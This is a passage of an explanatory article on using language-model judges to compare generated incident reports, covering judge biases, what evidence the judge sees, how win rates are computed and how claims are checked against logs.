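# Using a language model to judge which of two generated incident reports is better: bias, reliability and validity

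## How a judge model compares two incident reports

An incident report is a written account of what went wrong in an event, when, why, with what effect and how people responded. Organisations write them after software outages, security breaches, accidents and disasters, and language models now draft many of them. The developer of a system that writes such reports (a generator) will want to know whether it does better than a rival or its own previous version. A common method is to give a strong language model, the judge model, two reports on the same incident and ask which is more accurate and comprehensive. Accuracy is the degree to which a report's statements about the incident are true, and comprehensiveness is how much of what a reader needs to know the report contains. This is a pairwise comparison, and it ends in a win for one report or a tie. The developer repeats it over many incidents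 and quotes each generator's win rate, the share of comparisons it won.

How useful that percentage is depends on its reliability (how consistently repeated measurements give the same result) and its validity (how well it measures what people take it to measure). Both depend on details of the comparison that rarely appear next to the number.

### What the reports contain and who generates them

Incident reports in different trades use different headings but answer much the same questions. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes the summary that a Google security analyst writes to close an investigation. It covers the event that set off the investigation, the steps the analysts took, and the data or systems that an attacker reached. Auditors and lawyers rely on these summaries too, so a mistake can have legal consequences.

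*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) sets a fuller template for software outages, which requires a list of highlights, a description of the system, a phase-by-phase account of its behaviour, and a diagnosis with root cause, causal chain, evidence and degree of confidence. Its model summaries average 2,400 words. Humanitarian situation reports are similar documents that agencies write during a crisis, covering its scope and impact, the immediate needs and the relief effort. For incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world themselves, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that a report include activity logs with private data removed, the exact model and system version, and a description of the agent's tools.

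The source evidence for a report is the logs, messages, transcripts or other records that the writer works from and that a reader can check the report against. There is usually far too much of it, which is the main reason for automating the writing. Google (2024) estimated that a thorough security summary can take nearly an hour to write by hand, and found that its staff wrote summaries 51% faster with generative AI. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes the manual process in aid agencies as slow, costly and inconsistent, and presents a generator tested on 13 crises and more than 1,100 documents.

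Developers of AI agents have the same trouble with their own products. The record of a single agent run can fill tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so developers read a handful of runs and guess at the rest (Manglik and Vijay S., 2026). *Insights Generator* describes a system that reads every run in the collection and writes a report on the recurring problems.

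### Why overlap scores and expert review fell short

The older way to grade generated text automatically is to measure its overlap with a text that a person wrote. ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known of these metrics, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. Later variants compare numerical representations of meaning instead. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), a study of 44,340 incidents at Microsoft, applied six such metrics, some lexical and some semantic, to the causes and fixes that language models proposed. The researchers still considered the engineers who had owned each incident best qualified to assess the output.

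An overlap score hardly changes when a report says "the setting pointed to the test database" instead of "the setting pointed to the production database", because only one word differs. In an incident report, that word may be the whole finding. Kramer's team decided against overlap metrics for another reason, even though they had a human summary for every incident in their study. They wanted to know whether a language model could improve on those summaries, which a score for closeness to the human text cannot measure.

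In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, 15 security analysts read the records of real incidents in their everyday tools, then chose between two summaries shown in random order and explained their choice. A colleague had written one summary, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, had generated the other. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 comparisons and the generated one in 83. They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these error rates are out of date, but the design is still a good one for judging incident reports because the assessors were experts who had read the evidence.

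Human comparison also takes a lot of expert time. The 211 comparisons took a median of 56 minutes per analyst, and most of the analysts had over ten years' experience. A developer who revises a generator every week cannot recruit 15 such analysts each time. *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025), which also expresses distrust of automatic metrics, used the same kind of blind choice between A, B and a tie, again with human evaluators. A judge model replaces the human evaluator in this procedure, and the rest stays the same.

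### How the method became established

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its standard form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge the same answers.

When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, and human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A stricter count includes ties, and treats a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the answers were swapped. On that count, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4's 85% is based on 859 votes and its 66% on 1,343, so the 85% leaves out more than a third of the votes, including the close calls. Agreement rose from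 about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. A comparison between this month's generator and last month's is likely to fall at the lower end of that range.

The same study named three biases. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour a longer text more than its extra content merits. Self-preference, which they called self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to favour text written by the judge model or its model family more than the text's quality merits. They had too little data to determine whether judges have this bias. They proposed countering position bias with an order swap, in which the judge compares every pair twice, with each text first once, and a text wins only if the judge prefers it both times.

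All of this evidence concerns answers to chat questions, most of which are far shorter than an incident report and are not based on logs.

### One comparison, step by step

In an invented example, an engineer tells a coding agent to clear out test data. At 14:07 the agent deletes a table in the production database, which serves real customers, because a setting pointed to the wrong database. Service returns at 15:31, and the company has lost 2,140 orders. Two generators each write a report from the agent's transcript and the database logs. Report A is short and gives the right cause, but omits the lost orders. Report B is twice as long and fills every heading, from timeline to follow-up actions, but wrongly gives the cause as a faulty software update.

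The developer first removes anything that identifies the generators, labels the reports A and B, and picks their order at random. A program then puts the reports into a prompt with the task description, the criteria and the required verdict format. The judge model returns its verdict, and the program looks up which generator wrote the winning report and records the result.

Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, publish a protocol with all of these parts. Their system finds public datasets, analyses them and writes up the answer to a user's question, so its reports are data analyses, though the procedure carries over to incidents unchanged. Four component agents share the work. To find out what each contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and had a judge model compare the full system's report with the reduced system's report on 50 questions. The judge model, which did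 not know which system had written which report, decided on four criteria:

- factual consistency: which report has the better internal logic, and whether its data points match its analysis;
- completeness: which report better covers the clarification of the question, the data sources, the analysis and the conclusions;
- relevance: which report answers the question more directly;
- coherence: which report flows and reads better.

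The judge model returned a winner and an explanation for each criterion, plus an overall winner, in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The verdict depends a good deal on how the criteria are worded. In this protocol, completeness covers almost exactly the stages that the four agents carry out, so a system missing an agent starts at a disadvantage. Factual consistency concerns contradictions inside the report. Report B names the wrong cause, but that cause fits everything else in the report, so Report B could win on both factual consistency and completeness. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists "level of detail" among the qualities to reward, yet it also tells the judge model not to let length influence the verdict.

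Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) used a much simpler prompt in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, a study of mobile networks. They had a language model configure a simulated 5G base station and report on the outcome. They then generated reports on what would have happened if the operator had asked for something else. They could rerun the simulation, so they also had the true report for each altered request. GPT-4 received the true report and two generated reports, and had to choose the generated report that matched the true one better. The prompt ended with 'Answer with only one word: "A" or "B".' GPT-4 chose the new method's report in 92 of 100 cases and the main competing method's report in the other 8.

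That format allows no tie, so even a very small difference counts as a full win, and it leaves no explanation to check afterwards. The printed template also always puts the new method first, with its abbreviation next to the label. A margin of 92 to 8 probably reflects a real difference in quality. If the margin had been 56 to 44, position bias alone might have produced it, and there would have been no way to tell.

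### Comparing two reports or scoring each alone

A judge model can also score one report at a time. Iakovlev and colleagues use five labels, from mismatch to strong match, and convert them to numbers between 0 and 1. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on the failures of AI agents. It scores each report out of ten on five dimensions and rescales the total to 100.

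Marks are cheaper when there are many generators. *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of long research reports, compared 16 models pairwise, which makes 16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120 comparisons for every question, where 16 marks would have done. The weakness of marks is that they depend on how generously a rater uses the scale. Yang and colleagues had six experts grade the same reports as the judge model without knowing which system had produced them. One set of four reports shows the problem:

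| Report on failed tool-use tasks | Experts' mark | Judge model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| TraceSIR with Claude | 77 | 91.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude | 74 | 88.0 |
| TraceSIR with GLM-5 | 53 | 89.3 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5 | 40 | 80.7 |

The experts and the judge model agree on which report is best and which is worst. But the experts scored the two middle reports 21 points apart, while the judge model scored them 1.3 points apart and in the opposite order. The judge model's scores are crowded near the top of the scale, so they barely separate reports that the experts rated very differently. The main appeal of a direct comparison is that it makes the judge model choose between two reports.

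A pairwise comparison forces a choice between two reports, but it is harder to tell whether that choice is correct. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a study of generated reports for peacebuilding work, human experts scored reports from two generators using a yes-or-no questionnaire on relevance and completeness. The generators earned 62% and 64% of the possible points. When the experts chose between reports directly, they preferred the one from the lower-scoring generator 76% of the time. The direct choice may have captured real differences that the questionnaire missed, or it may equally have rewarded style. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, and a judge model's pairwise verdict leaves the same doubt.

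### What the judge model has to go on

A judge model's verdict depends on what the prompt contains besides the reports, whether or not the comparison is pairwise. Published evaluations use the same name for several arrangements, and a win rate means something different under each.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge model receives only the reports and the task. The protocol of Montazeri and colleagues works this way, listing reports and criteria but no dataset or model answer. In the invented incident, the judge model would find that Report A gives a wrong setting as the cause and Report B a faulty update, but nothing in the prompt would show which is right. It could easily see that Report A leaves out the missing orders, because Report B mentions them. This arrangement therefore exposes an omission more readily than a confident error, which in this case favours Report B, even though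 its stated cause is wrong.

Giving the judge a reference report, an account that the developer takes to be correct, changes how it weighs the two reports. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of a reference on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also contained an answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand on its own, the number fell to 3. A reference that named the wrong setting would likewise lead the judge to reject Report B.

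A judge model that relies on a reference can only be as accurate as that reference. Iakovlev and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark, since their judge models compare each summary with a reference and never receive the logs. They also noticed that one judge model, GPT-5.2, sometimes penalised harmless additions, such as extra values from the logs. Without the logs, a judge model can treat a true detail as invented because the reference omits it. New incidents often have no reference, because the generated report is the first account.

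In the fullest arrangement, the judge model also receives the source evidence. Kramer's analysts had such evidence too, and read the investigation record before they chose. For the invented incident, the judge model could look up the setting in the transcript, find no software update in the logs, and reject Report B's cause, even if nobody had written a correct version first. Some criteria require the evidence. The rubric for Slips, a tool that detects network intrusions, awards points for citing specific addresses, ports and event counts from the incident, and a judge needs the event data to check whether those details are real.

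The volume of logs makes it hard for a judge model to check a report against them. An incident in the Dynatrace benchmark comes with 56,000 log entries on average. A judge that has to find the decisive line among them must do much of the generator's task and can fail for the same reasons. The judge may also lack access to the full logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that agent logs often hold personal data, so a report may include only an edited version, and that some developers delete the full logs after a fixed period, in one case 30 days by default.

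### From verdicts to a win rate

Once the verdicts are in, the arithmetic is short:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) ÷ number of comparisons

Suppose two generators each report on the same 50 incidents, and the judge model prefers the first generator's report 24 times, prefers the second's 16 times, and declares 10 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the first generator's win rate is (24 + 5) ÷ 50, or 58%, and the second's is 42%. The two rates always add up to 100%, and a rate of 50% means the judge favored neither generator overall.

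Not everyone counts this way. *ReportLogic* leaves ties out altogether. Montazeri and colleagues give two formulas in the same paper, one with ties as half a win and one with wins alone over all 50 questions. The same verdicts then yield three different results:

| Treatment of ties | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 29 ÷ 50 = 58% | 21 ÷ 50 = 42% |
| Left out | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% |
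| Counted as no win | 24 ÷ 50 = 48% | 16 ÷ 50 = 32% |

Under the last rule the better generator scores below 50%, which affects how real results should be read. With GPT-4o Mini as the underlying model, the full PublicAgent system had a win rate of 88% on completeness and 42% on factual consistency against the version without its analysis agent. The 42% means that the full system was less consistent if ties counted as half, but it may still have been ahead if only wins counted. "Win rate" has another meaning at Slips, where a judge model scores the outputs of several models on each incident. There, a model's win rate is the share of incidents on which it came first, so parity among four models is 25%.

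Chance also affects the win rate, even with a faultless judge model. For the 50 verdicts above, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so a win rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 70%. That range includes 50%, which would mean no difference between the generators. Four times as many incidents would halve the margin.

The formula also discards the size of each difference. If the judge model prefers Report B because it covers more headings, the second generator gains one win, the same as it would if its report were identical to the other except for one slightly smoother paragraph. The win counts in full even though Report B would send engineers to examine a software update while the wrong setting stayed in place.

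## What accurate and comprehensive mean, and what the judge can check

A judge model asked which report is "more accurate and comprehensive" must give one answer to two questions. The two properties often conflict, because the surest way to avoid a false statement is to say less. The judge also can't determine either property from the reports alone. It has to infer accuracy and coverage from the rest of the prompt and its own general knowledge.

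### The two criteria and what resembles them

Writing the criteria as fractions shows how they differ:

accuracy = true statements in the report ÷ all statements in the report

comprehensiveness = needed facts that the report gives correctly ÷ all facts the reader needs

Accuracy is the share of a report's statements that are true, so a report consisting of one true sentence scores 100%. Comprehensiveness is the share of the information the reader needs that the report gives correctly, and somebody has to list what the reader needs. A wrong entry under the right heading therefore adds nothing to comprehensiveness, though it can easily look as if it does.

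Four other properties are easy to mistake for accuracy:

- plausibility: how likely a statement seems to a reader who has not checked it;
- internal consistency: whether the report's statements fit together;
- fluency: how well the report reads;
- grounding: whether the source evidence supports the report's statements.

In the invented incident, a coding agent deleted a production table because of a wrong setting. Report B falsely gives a faulty software update as the cause, though the logs contain no trace of an update. The explanation is plausible because faulty updates cause many outages. It also fits the rest of Report B and could be well written.

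Grounding comes closest to accuracy, but a statement can have either one without the other. Kramer and colleagues point out that security analysts write down hypotheses while they investigate, so the record of an incident may contain outdated or contradictory statements. A summary that repeats an abandoned hypothesis is supported by the record but false. One analyst in that study complained that a generated summary included a guess about how a key had leaked. The guess might have been right, but nothing in the record supported it.

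The evidence can also be an estimate. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a generator that reports on network attacks from the output of a detection system. In its worked example, the detection system is 78% confident that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. A report that gives this as the stage of the attack counts as supported, even if the detection system is wrong.

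### One verdict, two possible winners

Suppose a reader needs ten facts about the invented incident. Report A makes eight statements, all true, and supplies five of the ten facts. Report B makes 20 statements, 18 of them true, and supplies eight of the ten. Its two false statements name the software update and explain how it led to the deletion.

| | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
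| Report A | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Report B | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Report A scores higher on accuracy and Report B on comprehensiveness. With equal weights, Report B wins overall. If accuracy has weight *w* and comprehensiveness has weight 1 − *w*, Report A scores 50 + 50*w* and Report B scores 80 + 10*w*, so Report A wins only when *w* exceeds 0.75. A judge model that returns one letter applies some such weighting, but the developer never learns what it was, and the weighting may change from one incident to the next.

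The calculation also treats all statements as equal. The cause is one of 20 statements, and getting it wrong lowers Report B's score no more than getting a minor timestamp wrong. An engineer who has to prevent the next deletion would give the cause far more weight.

A developer can state in the prompt how to weight the criteria. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of question answering over legal documents, ranks factual correctness first and completeness second, so an answer with one wrong fact loses to an answer with none, even a shorter one. Report A wins under that rule. The rule is harsh, since a thorough report with one wrong timestamp would lose to a nearly empty one with no errors, but readers of the win rate at least know how the criteria were weighted. However, the rule does not help the judge find the wrong fact, and the study's prompt supplies no reference answer.

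The split between the criteria also appears in real incident summaries. In all, 18 Google analysts took part in the experiments of Kramer and colleagues, which drew on 50 closed incidents, ten each of cloud intrusion, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The researchers sorted by theme the reasons that 15 of them gave for their choices in the 211 blind comparisons:

| What analysts mentioned | Against the generated summary | In its favour |
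|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |

The generated summaries compared well with the human ones on completeness. They had serious gaps but often included details that the human summaries lacked. They did far worse on accuracy. The overall 61% preference for the human summaries shows neither pattern, so a developer who saw only that figure might spend months making the generator more thorough when the problem was false statements.

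The percentages are shares of comparisons, and an average of about four analysts judged each incident, so 42% does not mean that 42% of the 50 summaries contained an error. Some of the omissions are explained by the generator's instructions, which required two or three sentences without technical words or dates. Analysts complained of missing details in 62% of malware comparisons but only 24% of phishing comparisons, which suggests that these limits affected summaries of complicated incidents most.

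Even experts with the full record probably miss errors when they only have to choose between two texts. In a separate experiment, the analysts edited 75 generated drafts into finished summaries and reported correcting facts in 59% of them. The drafts and the task were different, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 42%. But analysts who are responsible for the finished text have reason to check every sentence, while those explaining a preference need only mention what decided it. A judge model in a pairwise comparison also only has to choose, which is the less demanding task.

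### Which errors each arrangement can expose

Most of the factual errors that the Google analysts caught could not be found by reading the summary alone. Three of them were in plausible, fluent statements. One summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Another implied that the malware had been blocked before it could run, although its first stage had run. A third said a project owner was working to improve security, which is not in the record.

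The table shows the most that a judge model can detect under each of the three arrangements described earlier:

| Problem | Reports only | Reports and a reference report | Reports and source evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report contradicts itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A report omits a fact that its rival gives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both reports omit the same fact | Only from general knowledge | If the reference gives it | If the judge finds it |
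| A report gives a false but plausible cause | No | If the reference gives the true cause | If the judge finds the decisive record |
| A report invents a detail on which the reference is silent | No | Not reliably, because true extra details look the same | If the evidence covers the point |
| A report repeats an error in the reference | No | No, and the judge may reward it | If the judge finds the decisive record |

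#### A perfect accuracy score without the evidence

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of how much an accuracy rating can establish. It describes a system, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that reads a plan for hazardous work, retrieves similar past events from a collection of 65,107 safety documents and writes a report on what could go wrong. These reports forecast hazards rather than describe a past incident, but they rely on incident records in much the same way. GPT-4 compared 20 reports with their work plans and rated them from 1 to 5. The average was 5.0 for accuracy, 4.0 for clarity and usefulness, and 3.0 for completeness and specificity.

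An average of 5.0 out of 5 means that all 20 reports received the top mark, so the rating could not separate a better report from a worse one. Das and colleagues conclude that retrieval effectively prevents unsupported claims, but they mention no incident records among the material GPT-4 received. A work plan describes a future job, so it would not normally show whether a past accident happened as the report describes it. GPT-4 justified its marks by writing that the reports consistently relied on "documented events and established safety protocols". A judge could reach that view from how a report cites its sources, without checking any of them.

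In another experiment in the same study, the researchers wrote 100 questions with reference answers from 15 safety documents and tested how well their retrieval system answered them. The best version scored 75.3% on a measure of factual agreement. This is not an error rate for the 20 reports, because answering questions is a different task from writing a risk report, but it shows that the underlying retrieval made mistakes when the answers could be checked. No expert checked the accuracy ratings. The generator also used GPT-4o, a model closely related to the judge, so self-preference is a further concern.

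The perfect score therefore shows only that GPT-4 detected no errors. The researchers could have tested whether it can detect errors by adding false statements to some of the reports and checking if the scores fell.

#### A reference instead of the logs

Iakovlev and colleagues ran that kind of test for SLS-Bench, their benchmark of outage summaries. They had a model reword all 90 reference summaries without changing their meaning, and then produce versions that kept most of the wording but changed the meaning. The judge models gave the reworded summaries an average of 0.99 out of 1 and the altered ones 0.17. The altered versions shared far more words with the originals, so the judges were responding to content. But the changes were large enough to alter the substance of a summary, so the result does not show how the judges would treat one wrong setting in an otherwise correct report of 2,400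 words.

The benchmark's scoring guide keeps the form of a report apart from its account of the incident. The judge assesses seven aspects:

- structure: whether the required headings and sections are there;
- system reconstruction: whether the report identifies the main components and how they interact;
- timeline structure: whether the phases have the right number, order and times;
- timeline progression: whether the report describes the right changes from one phase to the next;
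- diagnosis: whether it gives the right chain of faults;
- support alignment: whether the observations it cites support its conclusions;
- uncertainty: whether it expresses doubt where the reference does.

Diagnosis and timeline progression count most towards the overall label. A report that switches to a different trigger or chain of faults is a "mismatch" and scores 0, however complete its headings are. Report B would fail under this rule. Report A would lose marks for structure and missing content but keep its credit for the diagnosis.

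Separate scores also show where generators still fall short, which a single verdict on accuracy would have hidden. The best models came close to the maximum on diagnosis, but typically reached only 0.7 to 0.8 on timeline progression and support alignment. They usually reached the right diagnosis but left out or misread some of the evidence for it.

The judge sees the reference but no logs because this makes scoring simpler, faster and cheaper. However, it weakens the assessment of support especially. Under the guide, the judge should accept exact values that are missing from the reference, such as timestamps and counts, if they fit the reference's story and the report's own observations support them. Without the logs, the judge can check only whether these values are consistent with the reference and the rest of the report, so it could accept an invented log line that fits the story.

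The reference itself may also be unreliable. A language model turned each real outage report into a structured description of the system and its failure, and both the artificial logs and the reference were based on that description. A reference could therefore mention a fault that the logs never reveal. The researchers told GPT-5.2, which wrote the references, to include only what the logs would show, and then had the same model check them.

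One human evaluator, who did not know which model had written each summary, also graded 25 summaries from five models against the logs. The evaluator ranked the models in the same order as the judges but gave different scores. The strongest model received 0.95 from the evaluator and 0.63 from the judges. The evaluator used a shorter and more lenient guide, which accounts for at least part of the gap. With one evaluator and five incidents, the test supports the ranking of models whose scores are far apart but provides little evidence about the order of two with similar scores.

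#### Wrong verdicts with the right answer in the prompt

A correct reference makes an error detectable, but the judge can still miss the error or give it too little weight. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes such a failure in a Polish experiment based on the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. Given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, the judge model scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The human committee scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for cardinal errors. An incident report that names the wrong cause poses a similar problem, because most of it may be correct while that one error may decide its value.

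*REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to incident reporting. Its system answers staff questions about the operation of a supercomputing centre, including outages and downtime, by collecting records and writing a short report. The researchers tested it on 68 questions, with and without a control that blocks claims lacking suitable evidence. Two judge models scored each report against a guide listing required facts and prohibited claims, and a report passed if the two scores averaged at least 80 out of 100.

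| | Without the evidence control | With the evidence control |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that passed | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| Claims with valid support | 40.6% | 90.1% |

The share of supported claims more than doubled, while the judges' pass rate fell slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. The judges may have been right about the substance, since an unsupported claim can be true. The evidence control also enforces much the same rules about valid support as those used to measure the share of supported claims. But a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the control achieved nothing.

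The two judge models agreed on more than 96% of pass decisions. Konate and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement cannot replace evaluation by the people who run such centres. Two judges using the same guide can miss the same unsupported claim.

### Situation reports that look complete

The fullest study of the gap between coverage and grounding is Kumar (2026), *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, which tests whether what a judge model counts as a complete report matches the information that relief workers need. It compares 121 humanitarian situation reports by professional agencies with 261 generated ones on Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla and floods in Kerala. Two DeepSeek models wrote the generated reports from social media posts, using up to 400 posts for each day. The study scores each report separately rather than in pairs, so it produces no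 win rates.

To define completeness, Kumar had a language model list the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. Grouping and editing reduced the list to 15 kinds, which the study calls slots. They include casualties, displacement, food, funding, access and the report's own date and issuer. A judge model marks each slot as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and completeness is the average. A report with ten slots present, three partial and two absent scores 11.5 ÷ 15, or 0.77.

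With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best generated reports on Cyclone Idai averaged 0.827 and the professional ones 0.821. The difference of 0.006 has a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.059, so it does not show that the generated reports were better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the professional reports averaged 0.845 and the best generated ones 0.819, and two other judge models also scored the professional reports higher. Even with Gemini, removing three short "snapshot" documents from the professional set raised its average to 0.834. The best generator's prompt also included the names and definitions of the 15 slots the judge checks for, with an instruction to use the names as headings.

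#### Missing figures

A slot can be present without containing the right numbers. Kumar therefore extracted the figures from each generated report with a program, without any judge model, and compared them with the figures that agencies had published on the same day. For the three disasters with the most data, the generated reports reproduced very few:

| Disaster | Official figures that the generated reports reproduced | Official casualty figures reproduced |
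|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% |

Between 85% and 90% of the generators' figures matched a number in that day's posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked by hand were genuine, so the generators were not simply making numbers up. Most of the official numbers were missing from the posts, so even a stronger model could not have recovered them. The program found 14% to 20% of the official numbers in the posts, but that overstates the share, because only 4 of 25 matches checked by hand referred to the same thing.

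These reports were therefore well grounded in their source evidence but still described the disaster poorly. A judge model with access to the posts would have confirmed most of the figures, but could not have found how much was missing without the official record. Figures absent from the official reports are unverified, though they may still be true. The generated reports also gave their own date, issuing organisation and authority less fully than professional reports did in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge model that the study examined. Relief workers need those details to decide whether a figure is still current.

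#### A general quality score

Many developers ask the judge for a general impression without giving it a list of slots. Kumar also tested this approach by having Gemini rate the generated reports from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. The correlation between rating and completeness was 0.25 for Cyclone Idai but negative for both hurricanes, where more complete reports tended to get lower ratings. None of the three correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The safest reading is that the general rating carried little or no information about completeness, though a developer who validated it only on the cyclone might have concluded otherwise.

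#### Long reports cut short

Truncation also put the professional reports at a disadvantage. The program that prepared the judge's prompt cut every report after 20,000 characters, roughly 3,000 words, and 56 of the 100 professional reports on the three main disasters were longer than that. The judge marked these reports down for missing slots that may have been filled after the cut. When Kumar had Gemini score 12 of the affected reports again in full, their average completeness rose by 0.056, about nine times the apparent lead of the best generator. Of the 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, 30 exceeded the limit. If the same rise applied to all 30, the professional average for that disaster would go up by about 0.03, to roughly 0.85.

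In a pairwise comparison, the same fault would directly cause a report to lose. Both reports and their evidence must fit in one prompt, and a program that trims them to fit usually removes the end, where many incident reports list follow-up actions. The judge would then fault the longer report for omitting actions that the program had removed.

#### How far to trust the slot scores

Before relying on the judge models, Kumar scored 100 combinations of report and slot by hand, without seeing the models' marks. Half came from professional reports and half from generated ones, all on Cyclone Idai. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

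| Judge model | Same mark as the human | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 86% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 0.59 |

Most slots in the sample were present, so a judge that marked everything as present would have agreed with the human 72% of the time. Kappa corrects for that. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on professional reports but only 0.47 on generated ones, which are the reports a developer wants to evaluate. The only human rater had also approved the list of slots, so independent relief workers might agree with the models less. These problems don't affect the comparison of figures, which used neither the slots nor a judge model.

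### Checking claims one by one

The usual remedy is to check each statement separately instead of asking for an overall impression. A program splits the report into single claims, looks for the relevant evidence and has a model label each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence. The share of supported claims then measures grounding, and a reader can go directly to the contradicted claims.

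Phan and colleagues apply this to reports on network attacks. Their generator checks its own draft and writes a new one if fewer than 80% of its claims have support. The share of supported claims was 68% for an ordinary prompt and 92% for the full system. Part of that gain comes from optimising the same score that measures it, since the share was 86% without the final check. A report can also pass the threshold when an important claim lacks support. Their worked example accepts a report at 83%, which leaves about one claim in six unsupported, and the formula would allow that to be the claim about the cause.

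Counting supported claims does not measure what a report leaves out. Phan and colleagues analysed errors in 200 reports and found that reports made by filling in fixed templates had a rate of 5.2% for invented events but 22.5% for missing critical evidence. With the ordinary prompt, the rate of invented events was 21.4%. Measuring comprehensiveness requires a second check, which starts from a list of important facts and looks for each one in the report.

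Splitting a report into claims can introduce errors. "The agent deleted the table at 14:07 because of a faulty update" contains a true event, a true time and a false cause. If the program treats the sentence as one claim, the log entry for the deletion may seem to support all of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that, in general fact-checking, the checking model repeatedly accepted compound claims on partial evidence and sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. Incident records can also contain outdated evidence. If an engineer wrote at 14:20 that the update was probably to blame and corrected this an hour later, the first message would appear to confirm Report B.

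The program must also find the right evidence, which is hard when a report does not cite any. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, found an explicit citation on only 62.5% of the claims that needed checking. For the rest, its program had to work back through the report to find each claim's source.

Long evidence may not fit into the model. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), which checks claims against news articles, cut off any input beyond 40,960 tokens. Many current models accept far more than the small one in that study, but an average SLS-Bench incident has 56,000 log entries. Assuming 20 tokens per entry, that is more than a million tokens, and the program would have to supply the entries again or search them for every claim. Phan and colleagues avoid this problem because their detection system first reduces the logs to a short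 list of events and times. If that list omits the decisive event, a true statement about it counts as unsupported.

When evidence is incomplete, labelling claims only as true or false is not enough. Konate and colleagues label each piece of required evidence as present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. Invalid evidence is on the right topic but cannot support the claim, such as an outage record for another machine or another month. Evidence is unavailable when the search itself failed, for instance because a log server did not respond, and the system must not conclude from this that nothing happened. In one test question, the records showed that a faulty program had caused an outage but did not identify the user responsible, so the correct response was not to name anyone.

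Even with the labels, the full system gave an unqualified answer 77% of the time when the evidence called for a qualified answer or none. Recognising that the records cannot settle a question seems harder than matching a claim to a record that can settle it.

The check for omissions also has a weak point, its list of important facts. Most of the 56,000 log entries do not belong in a report, so somebody has to choose which facts to list. Kumar based the choice on professional practice, but kept only the 25 most widespread groups of information for review. The other groups held 57% of the items that the model had recorded. Many of these were fragments of topics already covered, but the final list does not include whether a report marks a figure as unconfirmed, so a generated report can present a rumoured death toll as fact without being penalised under that list.

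## Order effects and the repeatability of verdicts

Even a judge model that receives all the source evidence is of little use if its verdict changes while the reports stay the same. The reliability of a win rate depends on five things that can differ between one measurement and the next:

- order: which of the two reports comes first in the prompt;
- run: a judge model can answer the same prompt differently on another occasion;
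- wording: how the prompt describes the task and the criteria;
- judge: which model gives the verdicts;
- sample: which incidents the developer happened to test.

Generators also write a different report each time, so regenerating the reports adds further variation.

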